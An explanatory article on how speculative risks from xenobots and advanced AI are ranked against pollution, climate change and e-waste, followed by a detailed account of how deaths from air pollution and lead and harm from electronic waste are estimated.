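# Ranking pollution, climate change and electronic waste against speculative risks from advanced machines

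## What is compared, and how the argument runs

A risk-ranking argument is a claim that one danger deserves more or less concern because another is larger. People use such arguments both to defend and to criticise new technologies. Someone who builds a machine that alarms the public may reply that pollution or climate change does far more damage, while someone who fears the machine may reply that it could one day do worse than either. The machine is usually compared with a harm already under way, such as illness from polluted air, the effects of a warming climate, or damage from electronic waste (discarded products with a plug or a battery). The machines have included self-replicating nanomachines (hypothetical devices of molecular size that would build copies of themselves), xenobots (tiny living machines that researchers make from frog cells), and advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

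### What the researchers said

In November 2021 a team from the University of Vermont and Tufts University in Massachusetts reported that xenobots can replicate by gathering loose cells in their dish into new xenobots. In its news release, the University of Vermont acknowledged that some people might react with concern or even terror. Joshua Bongard, the computer scientist and roboticist who co-led the work, responded that xenobots "are not what keep me awake at night". The risks, in his view, are the next pandemic, "accelerating ecosystem damage from pollution" and "intensifying threats from climate change".

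Just before the quotation, the university's writer says that the machines are millimetre-sized, stay entirely inside a laboratory, are easy to extinguish, and have passed a review by federal, state and institutional ethics experts. If those conditions hold, they are enough to make the danger small, whether or not the climate is stable. Bongard speaks of pollution's damage to ecosystems, but the figures people most often quote for pollution are for human deaths.

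Michael Levin, the Tufts biologist who co-leads the research, makes a similar comparison in the Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, but he is answering a different question, whether people should be outraged that scientists make living machines out of skin cells. Levin grants that such machines call for new ethics, but writes that outrage "should be proportionally calibrated" and that the treatment of animals in factory farms is "by far a bigger problem world-wide". He is ranking moral wrongs, and neither the question nor his answer concerns xenobots hurting anyone, so the passage cannot serve as an estimate of danger. What keeps him up at night, he says, is the possibility that his field will fail to turn its discoveries into benefits for people who are ill. This adds the harm of not building the machines to the comparison.

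The best-known comparison involving AI is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, signed by AI scientists, company heads and other public figures and dated 30 May 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". It does not mention climate change, although the climate writer Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock both signed. The center, a non-profit, gave no reason for the omission in the statement's preamble or in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Commenters on *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offered guesses. One thought the omission tactically right, because many people would refuse to put AI on a par with climate change. Another thought pandemics and nuclear war were closer analogies, since fewer actors are involved and the disaster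 would come more abruptly. The omission alone does not show that the signatories ranked AI above climate change. The statement does not rank AI against pandemics or nuclear war either, although the press release's headline put AI "on Scale with Nuclear War".

Geoffrey Hinton, whose name heads the list of signatories, had explicitly compared AI with climate change earlier that month. Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had just left Google's parent company, Alphabet, to speak freely about the technology's risks. According to Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023), he said that he "wouldn't like to devalue climate change", which he called a huge risk too, and added: "But I think this might end up being more urgent." Fortune (2023) introduced the same quotation with a stronger claim that Hinton had not made, that even the threat of climate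 change "doesn't compare" to AI.

Hinton's ranking rests on how near he thinks the danger from AI is and on the lack of a known remedy. He told Reuters that it is easy to recommend what to do about climate change, because if people stop burning carbon, things will eventually be okay. With AI, he said, it is "not at all clear what you should do". He also thought the danger was close enough to justify putting a lot of resources into it immediately. He did not estimate which of the two would do more harm.

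One person could consistently accept what the xenobot makers and the AI researchers say about new machines, because they are talking about machines at different stages. Bongard and Levin describe xenobots as they exist in a dish. The Center for AI Safety describes a risk from "advanced, future AI systems". Its director, Dan Hendrycks, said at the time that nobody was attributing such dangers to GPT-4 or ChatGPT as they then stood, according to Cheddar's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts warn*. Bongard's reply doesn't cover what a later xenobot with other abilities might do outside a laboratory, and anyone who uses it as a model for dismissing AI risk needs a separate estimate for systems that nobody has built yet.

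### Hazard, risk and catastrophe

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, and a risk is the chance of that harm combined with its severity. Soot is a hazard, and the risk it poses to a person depends on how much of it she breathes and for how long. Confining xenobots lowers the risk they pose by making harm less likely, but it doesn't change what they are able to do.

A harm already occurring is damage that people or ecosystems suffer now. Investigators can observe part of it and estimate the rest. A speculative risk is a possible harm with no record of past cases from which to estimate its frequency. "Speculative" here describes the evidence and does not imply that the harm is imaginary. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on what could end humanity, attributes the difficulty of estimating this risk to the nature of extinction, which would take developments that either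 have had a very low probability historically or have no precedent.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term covers more than the "extinction" in the 2023 statement. It would include a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if billions of people lived on.

These labels fit outcomes better than technologies. Some harm from AI is already occurring. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, cite the Dutch tax administration, which relied on AI risk profiles when it wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. Extinction through AI is a speculative risk. Climate change spans both categories, since it includes the heat and storms of this decade and possible extremes that no one has observed. Pandemics have a long record, so the next one is not speculative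 in this sense, although nobody knows when it will come. Nuclear war is harder to place because one country has used nuclear weapons in one war, but no two nuclear-armed states have ever used them against each other. A contrast between "real" climate change and "speculative" AI therefore needs to specify which part of each is meant.

### The argument in four steps

Written out in full, a risk-ranking argument has this form:

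1. Estimate harm A, for example the deaths that polluted air causes in a year.
2. Estimate harm B, for example the deaths that an AI system beyond human control might cause, and the probability of that happening.
3. Put both on one scale.
4. Infer that the larger harm deserves more concern.

Speakers seldom state all of this. Bongard gives no figures for xenobots or pollution and names no scale, so the listener has to supply them. Leaving them out matters little for a machine in a sealed dish, because almost any scale would give the same ranking. It matters much more when one of the harms is a small or unknown chance of an enormous loss.

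Some critics object to the step of the argument that estimates the speculative harm. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that sorts opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records two speakers who hold that AI doom is mere speculation and that putting a probability on it is therefore invalid. If they are right, there is no valid estimate for AI, so nobody can conclude that it is a larger or smaller danger than climate change.

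The common scale draws a different objection. A natural way to build one is to multiply the probability of each outcome by how bad it would be. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that if extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero makes the product infinite. Extinction, however unlikely, then outranks every harm that leaves survivors. They liken this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slim chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. The objection is sound against infinite losses, but it has less force against someone who counts a finite number of deaths, such as everyone now alive, because a low enough probability will bring the product below the toll of an ordinary harm.

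The last step, from "larger" to "more deserving of concern", leaves the most unstated, because "concern" can mean several things. In the four statements above, Bongard speaks of worry, Levin of moral outrage, the signatories of priority in policy, and Hinton of urgency. A person could rank the same two harms differently on each. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that global priorities should be urgent as well as important. They note that the signatories left out climate change, which in its catastrophic form has very likely already begun. They suspect that most signatories think runaway AI is still some way off and depends on a scientific advance that nobody can anticipate.

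McKibben's defence of his signature works as a reply to this. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, asked him why he had signed when the statement might take attention from the climate. McKibben answered that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time. At the time of those warnings, most climate damage was still only forecast. Always putting existing harms first would have meant waiting then, too. The analogy shows that an early warning can be right, but it gives no reason to think this one is.

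### Three conclusions

From much the same comparison people go on to dismiss the speculative risk, to put it first, or to act on both dangers.

Some critics dismiss the risk from AI more fully than others. *Why They Disagree* records five speakers who see climate change, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI-enabled conflict as near-certain threats, or at least more credible ones than an AI takeover, which they consider speculative, distant or physically constrained. Richards and colleagues are milder. They accept that a superintelligent AI (one better than people at almost any cognitive task) could cause extinction, and they want some research on the risk to continue, but they deny that it belongs among global priorities such as climate change and pandemic prevention. Their case depends on the risk being improbable. They argue that AI systems need people to mine metals, build chips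 and run power plants, and that an economy that could do without people would take so long to build that there would be many chances to notice and intervene. They add that societies spend relatively little on asteroid strikes, a known extinction risk, because a strike is improbable. That comparison supports their case only if AI catastrophe is improbable too, which the signatories of the 2023 statement would dispute. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes a separate complaint, which it labels the distraction argument, that talk of extinction draws effort away from present harms. This could be true whatever the size of the risk.

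The case for putting the speculative risk first often draws on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority today. An existential catastrophe would harm the living and could also prevent all later generations from being born, so longtermists give it more weight than the number of present deaths alone would justify. Many of them also regard AI as the leading source of such risk this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that if the leading arguments for AI catastrophe fail, poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes, even for someone who accepts everything longtermists say about the value of the future. The conclusion is therefore very sensitive to the estimate of harm B, which has the least evidence behind it.

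Others deny that we must choose between these risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people should not care about both the short-term and long-term risks of AI, and about the connections between them. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) find a "false appearance of scarcity" in the demand that safety work wait until other problems are addressed. Richards and colleagues reply that the scarcity is real, since governments can pass only so many laws in a year and researchers can study only so many problems.

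Brauner and Chan, who helped to write the 2023 statement, give a more developed answer. They argue that present and future harms from AI share root causes: nobody knows how to design systems that reliably behave as intended, and competition pushes companies to release them without enough checks. Independent audits of AI developers, for example, could catch biased systems now and uncontrollable ones later. They compare the situation with climate change, which requires people to deal with air pollution and current disasters while also preventing worse weather in future. The comparison fits their argument because burning fossil fuels causes much of the pollution as well as the warming, so one measure reduces both. They concede that work on present harms from AI sometimes differs from work on extinction. In those cases, someone still has to decide how to divide resources between the two.

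## How deaths from pollution are counted

Researchers have to estimate deaths from pollution because doctors certify the disease that killed a patient, such as a heart attack or stroke, and these diseases also kill people who breathe clean air. The estimate is the number of deaths that would not have happened that year if the air had been cleaner. The best-known estimates come from the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), an international project led by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington. Its method, comparative risk assessment, compares the actual world with a hypothetical one in which everyone's exposure is low.

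### From exposure to a death toll

Hay, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, describe the GBD's 2023 round. For each risk factor, they combine four inputs: people's exposure to it, a low reference exposure, the extra risk at each level above that reference, and the number of deaths from each disease the risk factor can cause.

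The main pollutant in outdoor air is fine particles, or PM2.5, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across. The researchers divide the globe into squares about 11 kilometres wide and estimate the average concentration in each from ground monitors, satellites and models of the atmosphere. They then weight each square by its population. For smoke inside homes, they start from surveys of how many people cook with wood, coal or dung.

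The reference exposure is the level that would minimise risk and is at least theoretically possible. It can be above zero because even air in remote places contains some particles.

The exposure-response function gives a relative risk (RR) for each concentration, which is the death rate at that concentration divided by the death rate at the reference level. For air pollution, the RR comes mostly from cohort studies, which follow large groups of people for years and compare death rates in dirtier and cleaner places. Researchers pool many such studies into one curve for each disease.

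For a group of people who all breathe the same air, the share of deaths attributable to pollution is

attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

With a relative risk (RR) of 1.25, a group that would have had 100 deaths in clean air has 125. Pollution accounts for the extra 25, which are 20% of the 125 deaths. The 25% increase implied by the RR is relative to the 100 deaths expected in clean air, so it is not pollution's share of all deaths.

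A real population breathes air of many different qualities. If pᵢ is the share of people at exposure level i, and Σ means adding up over all the levels, the population attributable fraction (PAF) is

PAF = Σ pᵢ(RRᵢ − 1) / [1 + Σ pᵢ(RRᵢ − 1)]

Take a city with 2,900 deaths from heart disease in a year. All the numbers here are invented.

| Share of people | PM2.5 (micrograms per cubic metre) | RR | Share × (RR − 1) |
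|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 (reference) | 1.0 | 0 |
| 30% | 25 | 1.2 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 50 | 1.5 | 0.10 |

The last column adds up to 0.16, so the PAF is 0.16/1.16, or 13.8%. That share of 2,900 is 400 attributable deaths. The researchers would repeat this for stroke, lung cancer and the other diseases on their list, then add up the results.

Suppose a second team uses the same pollution data and death records but a flatter curve, with an RR of 1.3 at the highest concentration. Its total for the city is about 310 deaths. A third team uses the same data and the original curve but picks a lower reference level, relative to which even the cleanest half of the city has a 4% higher risk. That raises every RR by 4% and the total to nearly 500.

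### The totals for 2023

The Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air 2025* (2025) presents the GBD's results for air. It attributes 7.9 million deaths in 2023 to air pollution (95% uncertainty interval 6.4 to 9.4 million), about one in eight worldwide. Outdoor fine particles account for 4.9 million (3.9 to 6.1 million) and household smoke for 2.8 million (2.1 to 3.7 million). Ozone, a gas that forms when sunlight acts on fumes from engines and industry, accounts for 470,000 (108,000 to 800,000).

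These parts add up to almost 8.2 million, more than the total, because they overlap. Someone who cooks over a wood fire in a smoggy city breathes both household and outdoor pollution, and her death can be attributed to both. Researchers correct for this in the total, but little is known about how many people breathe both kinds of polluted air, according to official notes on the equivalent United Nations indicator reproduced by PCBS (2023), the Palestinian statistics bureau.

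The institute also attributes 232 million years of healthy life lost (DALYs) to air pollution. It gives no uncertainty interval for that total, but it does give one for the 124 million due to outdoor particles (101 to 147 million). Hay and colleagues estimate the worldwide loss from all causes at 2.80 billion, so air pollution accounts for about 8% of it.

Dividing 232 million years by 7.9 million deaths gives about 29 years per death, which seems high when nearly 5 million of the dead were over 70. The figure is high partly because some of the dead were infants, each of whom counts for a whole lifetime, and because the total includes years of illness. The GBD also, by convention, assigns each death the standard life expectancy for someone of that age, even if the person was already ill and could not have expected to live that long.

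The intervals understate the real uncertainty. Hay and colleagues calculate each estimate 250 times, varying the inputs within their plausible ranges, and report the interval that contains the middle 95% of results. This accounts for uncertainty about the inputs but not for the different models other teams might have built, which cause the larger disagreements.

### Why other teams get different totals

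The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes lower figures. Its *Ambient (outdoor) air pollution* (2024) links outdoor and household pollution together to 6.7 million deaths a year, and outdoor pollution alone to 4.2 million in 2019. WHO's latest annual statistics give 6.6 million for 2021, according to UNB's *World Health Statistics 2026*. The choice of year explains little of the gap, because DevelopmentAid's *New SDG data shows stalled progress on air pollution and health* (2026) reports that particle levels have hardly changed since 2020. More of the gap comes from which harms are counted. WHO's indicator has traditionally covered only particles and left out dementia, which the GBD added in its 2023 round. Taking ozone and the 626,000 dementia deaths out of the 7.9 million leaves about 6.8 million, which is close to WHO's figure, although the two are not fully comparable because they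 also treat diabetes differently.

The same change makes it hard to compare one edition of *State of Global Air* with the next. The GBD recalculates every year back to 1990 in each round, and this time it revised the relative risks as well as adding dementia, so trends are only meaningful within one edition. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, reported a slight drop after comparing the 7.9 million with the previous edition's 8.1 million for 2021. In the current edition, the age-adjusted death rate from air pollution fell by 21% between 2013 and 2023. The number of deaths from noncommunicable diseases attributable to polluted air rose from 5.99 million in 2000 to 6.8 million in 2023.

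The gap is bigger between the GBD and *Air pollution deaths attributable to fossil fuels* (Lelieveld, Haines and colleagues, 2023), which attributes 8.34 million deaths a year (5.63 to 11.19 million) to outdoor particles and ozone, excluding household smoke. The GBD's nearest equivalent is a little over 5 million. One reason is that the GBD counts only deaths from diseases on its list, while Lelieveld and colleagues estimate deaths from all causes. They cannot assign about 20% of their total to a defined disease, though they suspect high blood pressure and degenerative brain disease. Without that 20%, their total would be about 6.7 million.

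Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the curve relating exposure to risk. The GBD's curve draws on studies of household smoke and secondhand tobacco smoke as well as outdoor air, as *Health effects of carbonaceous PM2.5 compounds from residential fuel combustion* explains. Those studies show what happens at very high exposures, but using them assumes that a particle from a cigarette does about as much harm as one from a power station. Lelieveld and colleagues used a newer risk model. *A comprehensive review/expert statement on environmental risk factors of cardiovascular disease* describes one such model, FUSION, which is built on cohort studies from various countries.

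Estimates differ most on deaths from fossil fuels, the figure that matters most to anyone weighing climate policy. The Health Effects Institute attributes 1.34 million of its 4.9 million outdoor air pollution deaths to fossil fuels. *The 2021 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2021), part of a yearly review, took its curve from the GBD and gives a similar figure for 2019, 1.1 million out of 4.0 million. Lelieveld and colleagues estimate 5.1 million, which Scimex's *Fossil fuels account for 5 million extra air pollution deaths per year* gives as 61% of their total.

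The curve cannot explain the whole difference, because the shares differ as well as the totals. Applying the 61% to the GBD's outdoor deaths would give about 3 million, still more than twice the institute's number. The rest of the difference must come from how each team assigns deaths to sources. If a curve flattens in very dirty air, removing one source from a smoggy city saves few lives while the other sources remain, but many if they have already been removed. A team that divides deaths in proportion to each source's particles can therefore get a different answer from a team that recalculates the deaths without fossil fuels.

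In 2021 Karn Vohra and colleagues attributed 10.2 million deaths in 2012 to particles from fossil fuels alone, more than Lelieveld and colleagues attribute to all outdoor sources combined. Their curve relating particle concentration to death rates, which comes from a pooled analysis of cohort studies, has higher death rates even at low concentrations. The interval around their estimate runs from minus 47.1 million to 17 million, and its lower end would mean that pollution saves lives. Quoting the central figure without this interval would not be reasonable.

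| Estimate | Year | All sources covered (millions) | Fossil fuels (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | 2023 | 7.9, outdoor and household | 1.34 |
| WHO | 2019 | 4.2, outdoor only | – |
| *The 2021 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* | 2019 | 4.0, outdoor particles only | 1.1 |
| Lelieveld and colleagues | 2019 | 8.34, outdoor only | 5.1 |
| Vohra and colleagues | 2012 | – | 10.2 |

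The reference level makes less difference to a world total, though it can matter a lot in a clean country. *Mortality burden attributable to long-term exposure to fine particulate matter*, a Korean study of older adults, set it at 5 micrograms per cubic metre, the WHO guideline. A French team cited by the Health Effects Institute used 3. Lowering the level from 5 to 3 raises the pollution that counts as excess from 3 micrograms to 5 in a city at 8 micrograms, but only from 55 to 57 in a city at 60. Less than 1% of the world's people live where the air meets the guideline, and India and China alone have 52% of all air-pollution deaths.

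### Lead, and pollution as a whole

Lead reaches people through old paint, water pipes, contaminated food, battery recycling and the dismantling of e-waste. It damages children's brains, and in adults it raises blood pressure and harms the arteries. Estimates of its death toll have varied even more than those for air pollution, again because of the curve. The GBD's 2019 round estimated about 900,000 deaths. In 2023, Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana of the World Bank estimated that lead caused 5.5 million deaths from heart and circulatory disease in 2019.

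The GBD had counted lead's effect on heart disease only where lead raised blood pressure. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana used studies that relate lead in the blood directly to deaths, so they also captured harm that doesn't involve blood pressure. In the 2023 round of the GBD, Hay and colleagues estimate lead's effect on ischaemic heart disease (narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart) directly, so the old figure of 900,000 deaths comes from a method the GBD has since abandoned.

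That older figure is also part of the best-known estimate of deaths from all pollution. The Lancet Commission on pollution and health, a group of researchers convened by the medical journal, estimated in its 2022 update that pollution caused about 9 million deaths in 2019, one in six worldwide. Air pollution caused 6.7 million of them, unsafe water 1.4 million and lead 0.9 million. The commission relied on GBD data, so its total is not an independent check on the GBD.

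People sometimes attribute the nine million deaths a year from all pollution to air pollution alone. A Down To Earth article on a United Nations report is headlined *Air pollution killing nine million a year as warming worsens air quality*, but its summary attributes the nine million deaths to "pollution". The headline's figure is a million or two higher than the GBD's figure for air pollution.

### What an attributable death is not

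Attributable deaths are estimated statistically, and doctors almost never identify pollution as the cause of a particular death. The known exception is Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah, a nine-year-old girl in the United Kingdom. After a ruling in 2020, her death certificate is thought to be the first anywhere to list air pollution as a cause. In the invented city, 400 of the 2,900 heart deaths are attributable to pollution, but examining the bodies could not show which 400.

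Even the number of deaths from each disease is partly an estimate. Of some 61 million deaths worldwide in 2023, only about a third were reported with a cause, according to an article on POZ about WHO's 2026 statistics. Where records are missing, modellers have to estimate how many people died of a disease before they can multiply that number by the fraction attributed to pollution.

A death attributed to pollution can also be attributed to other risk factors. A smoker with high blood pressure who lives beside a motorway may die of a heart attack that would not have happened without all three risks, and his death can then be counted under each. *Burden trends and disparities of metabolic risk-attributable peripheral arterial disease in China* notes that the fractions for different risk factors can add up to more than 100%. Air pollution can fairly be ranked second among the GBD's risk factors,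 behind high blood pressure, but adding their death tolls would count some people twice.

Most of these deaths are early, meaning that the person would otherwise have died later of something else. Cleaner air postpones them, often by years, but a count of deaths doesn't measure the delay. It gives the same weight to a child with pneumonia and a man of 85 with heart failure. This is one reason to look at years of healthy life lost as well, particularly when comparing pollution with a catastrophe that would kill people of every age. The count can also miss people whose deaths pollution brings forward within the same year, for example from December to March, because the yearly total doesn't change.

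Not all of the 7.9 million deaths are avoidable. The reference level is a theoretical minimum, and some particles are desert dust. Qatar has the highest average concentration in the world, at 108 micrograms per cubic metre, and the Health Effects Institute attributes the high levels there and in Saudi Arabia partly to windblown dust. The Lancet Countdown estimates that human activity was the source of 3.3 million of the 4.0 million deaths it counted for 2019. Deaths in a given year also reflect exposure in earlier years, so the total would not fall to zero next year even if the air became clean tomorrow.

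### How strong the causal evidence is

The obvious worry about cohort studies is that people in polluted places may die young for reasons other than the pollution. Poorer people often live in dirtier places, and they may also smoke more and get worse medical care. Researchers adjust for the differences they have measured, but they can't be sure they have measured them all.

The evidence for a causal link is nevertheless strong for heart and lung disease. Thousands of studies have examined the link over several decades, and laboratory work on cells and animals has shown how particles could cause harm. They inflame the lungs, and some pass into the blood. Individual studies do disagree. The Korean study found no positive association between fine particles and lung cancer, so its death toll excludes lung cancer.

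The evidence for dementia is much thinner. The estimate is 626,000 deaths, with an interval from 75,000 to 1.8 million, and the Health Effects Institute acknowledges that few studies come from poorer countries and that diagnosis varies. A more cautious total that leaves out dementia is still more than 7 million deaths. Hay and colleagues also calculate a conservative curve for many pairs of risk and disease, close to the weakest effect that the studies allow. They use it to grade the evidence from one to five stars, but not to calculate the headline totals.

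Natural experiments, in which a policy or an accident changes the air in some places but not in similar ones, are another check. Wealth and smoking habits are less likely to explain later differences between these places. From 2015 China banned household coal burning in many northern villages and subsidised electric or gas heating. Outdoor fine particles fell by 2.4 to 7 micrograms per cubic metre more in covered regions than in nearby ones. Around Beijing, heart attacks fell by 6.6% in townships where the programme reached most homes.

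However, the ban also made homes warmer. A separate study of the programme found that residents' blood pressure fell slightly, thanks to both warmer rooms and cleaner indoor air. The heating may therefore have prevented some of the heart attacks. The experiment is good evidence that replacing coal stoves helps people within a few years, but it covers one region and a modest change in pollution. It can't show whether the curve is right at the much higher concentrations that millions of people in South Asia breathe, where the rival totals differ most.

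## How the harm from electronic waste is measured

The most often quoted figure for e-waste is the 62 million tonnes the world generated in 2022. It comes from the Global E-waste Monitor (2024), which Baldé, Kuehr and colleagues wrote for the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and Institute for Training and Research (UNITAR). Unlike the 7.9 million deaths attributed to air pollution, this figure doesn't measure harm to anyone.

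Weight is a poor guide to harm because some products are far more dangerous than others. Lamps make up about 3% of e-waste by weight but release up to 95% of its mercury. How a discarded product is handled matters just as much. An old fridge adds the same weight to the total whether a specialised plant extracts its refrigerant gas and disposes of it safely or a scrap dealer cuts the pipes, letting the gas escape and warm the climate.

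### From sales to tonnes

Nobody weighs all the world's discarded electronics. Statisticians estimate the total from the weight of products sold in earlier years and the time people keep them. They group the products into about 54 types, according to ITU's *Global E-waste Monitor 2017* (2017), and give each type an average weight and a spread of lifetimes. For one type of product, the waste in year t is

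waste in year t = Σ (tonnes sold in year s) × (share discarded at age t − s)

with the sum running over all the earlier years of sale. Take an invented country where 20% of toasters last two years, 50% last three and 30% last four.

| Year of sale | Tonnes sold | Age in 2022 | Share discarded at that age | Waste in 2022 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 100 | 4 | 30% | 30 |
| 2019 | 120 | 3 | 50% | 60 |
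| 2020 | 200 | 2 | 20% | 40 |

The country's estimated toaster waste for 2022 is 130 tonnes. If each toaster lasts a year longer than assumed, and shops sold 80 tonnes in 2017, the estimate drops to 98 tonnes. Changing the assumed lifetime lowers the estimate by about a quarter, even though the sales records are the same.

Estimating waste from recent sales would be simpler, but would overstate it when sales are growing. Companies sold 96 million tonnes of electrical goods in 2022, about 34 million more than became waste. WEEE Forum's *Towards more meaningful and robust WEEE management targets* (2025) concludes that the European Union's sales-based collection target is unachievable, mainly because sales of long-lived products have grown so strongly. Baldé and colleagues assume that solar panels last 22 years. They also count a dead phone in a drawer as still in use, since its owner hasn't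 discarded it.

### Where the 62 million tonnes go

Countries documented the proper collection and recycling of 13.8 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022, or 22.3% of the total. The Global E-waste Monitor estimates that about 16 million tonnes of the rest went to collectors and recyclers outside the formal system in richer countries. Another 14 million went out with ordinary rubbish, mostly to landfill. Poorer countries without proper facilities handled about 18 million tonnes, mostly through informal workers.

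These 18 million tonnes are 29% of the total. *Health Risks Awareness of Electronic Waste Workers in the Informal Sector*, a study from Nigeria, gives the share of e-waste recycled informally in developing countries as about 80%. The higher figure may come from assuming that informal workers in those countries recycled all undocumented waste. Exports are also smaller than people often suppose. Baldé and colleagues estimate that uncontrolled shipments carried 3.3 million tonnes from high-income to middle- and low-income countries in 2022, about 5% of all e-waste.

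The same team estimates that informal workers in poorer countries recovered metals worth about $12 billion in 2022, more than the $9 billion recovered through formal schemes, so informal recycling isn't simply dumping. People do the work for the income, which makes the most dangerous part of the trade hard to stop.

The monitor projects 82 million tonnes of e-waste for 2030 and expects the documented share to fall to 20% if recycling grows no faster than it has so far. The previous edition, which UNU's *Global E-Waste Surging* (2020) summarises, projected 74 million. Baldé and colleagues also recalculated earlier years using new national data, so they warn against comparing their collection rates with those in older editions.

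The 2024 Global E-waste Monitor still appears to be the latest global edition. UNITAR's *E-waste Statistics Guidelines (Third Edition)*, a newer guide to the method, repeats the figure of 62 million tonnes of e-waste for 2022. Global E-waste Monitor's *New National E-waste Monitor highlights Kenya’s growing circular economy opportunity* (2026) describes a monitor that covers only Kenya, which generated an estimated 56,000 tonnes in 2025.

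### What the releases and costs include

Baldé and colleagues come closer to measuring harm when they estimate what escapes from badly managed waste. They put it at 58 tonnes of mercury a year and 45,000 tonnes of plastic containing brominated flame retardants, toxic chemicals that manufacturers add to stop plastic from catching fire. The second figure is the weight of all such plastic that doesn't receive proper treatment, rather than the weight of the chemicals in it. Neither figure measures how much of these substances people breathed in or swallowed.

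The team also puts a price on the damage. It estimates how much of each pollutant escapes from e-waste in ordinary rubbish or outside formal systems, then assigns a cost to the resulting harm to health and the environment. The total for 2022 is $78 billion, made up of:

- $36 billion for greenhouse gases
- $22 billion for mercury, which includes illness, lost productivity and wages, and a monetary value for working lives
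- $19 billion for plastic released into the environment
- less than $1 billion for lead

These totals depend heavily on the prices used to calculate them. Mismanaged refrigerants released gases equivalent to 145 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the climate cost works out at roughly $250 per tonne. Halving that price would take $18 billion off the total. The mercury cost works out at about $380,000 per kilogram.

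The $78 billion doesn't measure harm to health, because almost half of it is climate damage. A ranking that listed climate change separately would count that part twice. The total also leaves out a good deal of harm to health, including harm from some of the practices that worry doctors most. Baldé and colleagues could not quantify the costs of flame retardants, cadmium or crude informal recycling.

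A smaller figure, $37 billion, is the net loss after adding $10 billion for treatment and subtracting the value of recovered metals and avoided emissions. It is even less suitable as a measure of injury, because a higher copper price can reduce it without improving anyone's health.

### From scrap to injury

E-waste causes illness most directly in informal workshops and scrapyards, where workers burn the plastic off cables for the copper and soak circuit boards in acid to extract the gold. The fires release lead and other metals, and burning PVC insulation also produces dioxins, which can cause cancer and persist for years in soil and food. Used acid carries metals into the ground and nearby water. Broken lamps give off mercury vapour.

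Workers breathe the smoke and handle the scrap. Their children may live beside the workshops, and small children swallow contaminated dust when they put their hands in their mouths. The pollution can outlast the trade. *E-Waste and Harm to Vulnerable Populations* points out that a site stays contaminated even after new exposure stops.

The best-studied place is Guiyu, a recycling town in southern China. Huo, Peng and colleagues tested children under six there and in the neighbouring town of Chendian (*Elevated Blood Lead Levels of Children in Guiyu*, 2007). The average blood lead level was 15.3 micrograms per decilitre among 165 children in Guiyu, about 54% higher than the 9.94 among 61 children in Chendian. If some of Guiyu's pollution reached Chendian, the comparison would understate the effect of recycling, but the towns may also have differed in other ways that affect lead levels.

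Lead in the blood is evidence of exposure, but not of illness. *Effect of lead exposure from electronic waste on haemoglobin synthesis in children* also measures haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The researchers compared 224 children aged three to six in Guiyu with 204 in a town without e-waste pollution. Lead levels were higher in Guiyu, and the Guiyu children with more lead had less haemoglobin. Shortages of iron, folate or vitamin B12 can also lower haemoglobin, but the two groups had similar levels of folate, B12 and ferritin, the protein that stores iron. No child had thalassaemia, an inherited cause of anaemia. These checks make lead a more likely explanation, but the study measured lead and haemoglobin at only one point in time, so it can't show which changed first.

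*Human Body Burden of Heavy Metals and Health Consequences of Pb Exposure* reviews 48 studies of blood lead in Guiyu, more than 93% of which found higher levels among local people. It also reports that children's levels fell sharply in the years before the review, possibly because of restrictions on recycling. The 2007 average is therefore a poor guide to blood lead in Guiyu today, let alone in other recycling towns.

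Agbogbloshie, a scrapyard in Accra, Ghana, was one of the busiest e-waste sites in the world until its demolition in July 2021. Workers there burned cables in the open. *Environmental Injustice and Electronic Waste in Ghana* lists respiratory infections, bronchitis and scarring of the lungs among the reported effects of breathing such fumes. It is hard to tell how much of this illness e-waste causes, because people in a large city also breathe other smoke.

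Some injuries from electronic-waste work are not caused by poisoning. *Musculoskeletal Disorder Symptoms among Workers at an Informal Electronic-Waste Recycling Site* examines aches and strains among workers at Agbogbloshie. *Investigation of Exposure to Plasticizers Among Electronic Waste Recycling Workers* lists headaches, back pain and blurred vision among the risks of dismantling equipment without proper tools or protection. Estimates of mercury or lead releases would not include these harms.

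The WHO's 2021 report on e-waste and child health, *Children and Digital Dumpsites*, counts people at risk, not people harmed. It reports that as many as 12.9 million women work in the informal waste sector, and that more than 18 million children and adolescents work in informal industry, of which waste processing is only one part. Neither figure is specific to e-waste. Baldé and colleagues cite a study of 11 million informal waste workers of both sexes in low- and middle-income countries, which is fewer than the WHO's figure for women alone. The definitions may differ, but even the size of the workforce is evidently uncertain.

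### Why there is no global death toll

There appears to be no global estimate of deaths or healthy years lost because of e-waste. The Global E-waste Monitor does not give one, and the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD) includes lead among its risk factors but not e-waste. To calculate an attributable fraction for e-waste, researchers would need the same kinds of exposure and risk data that they use for air pollution.

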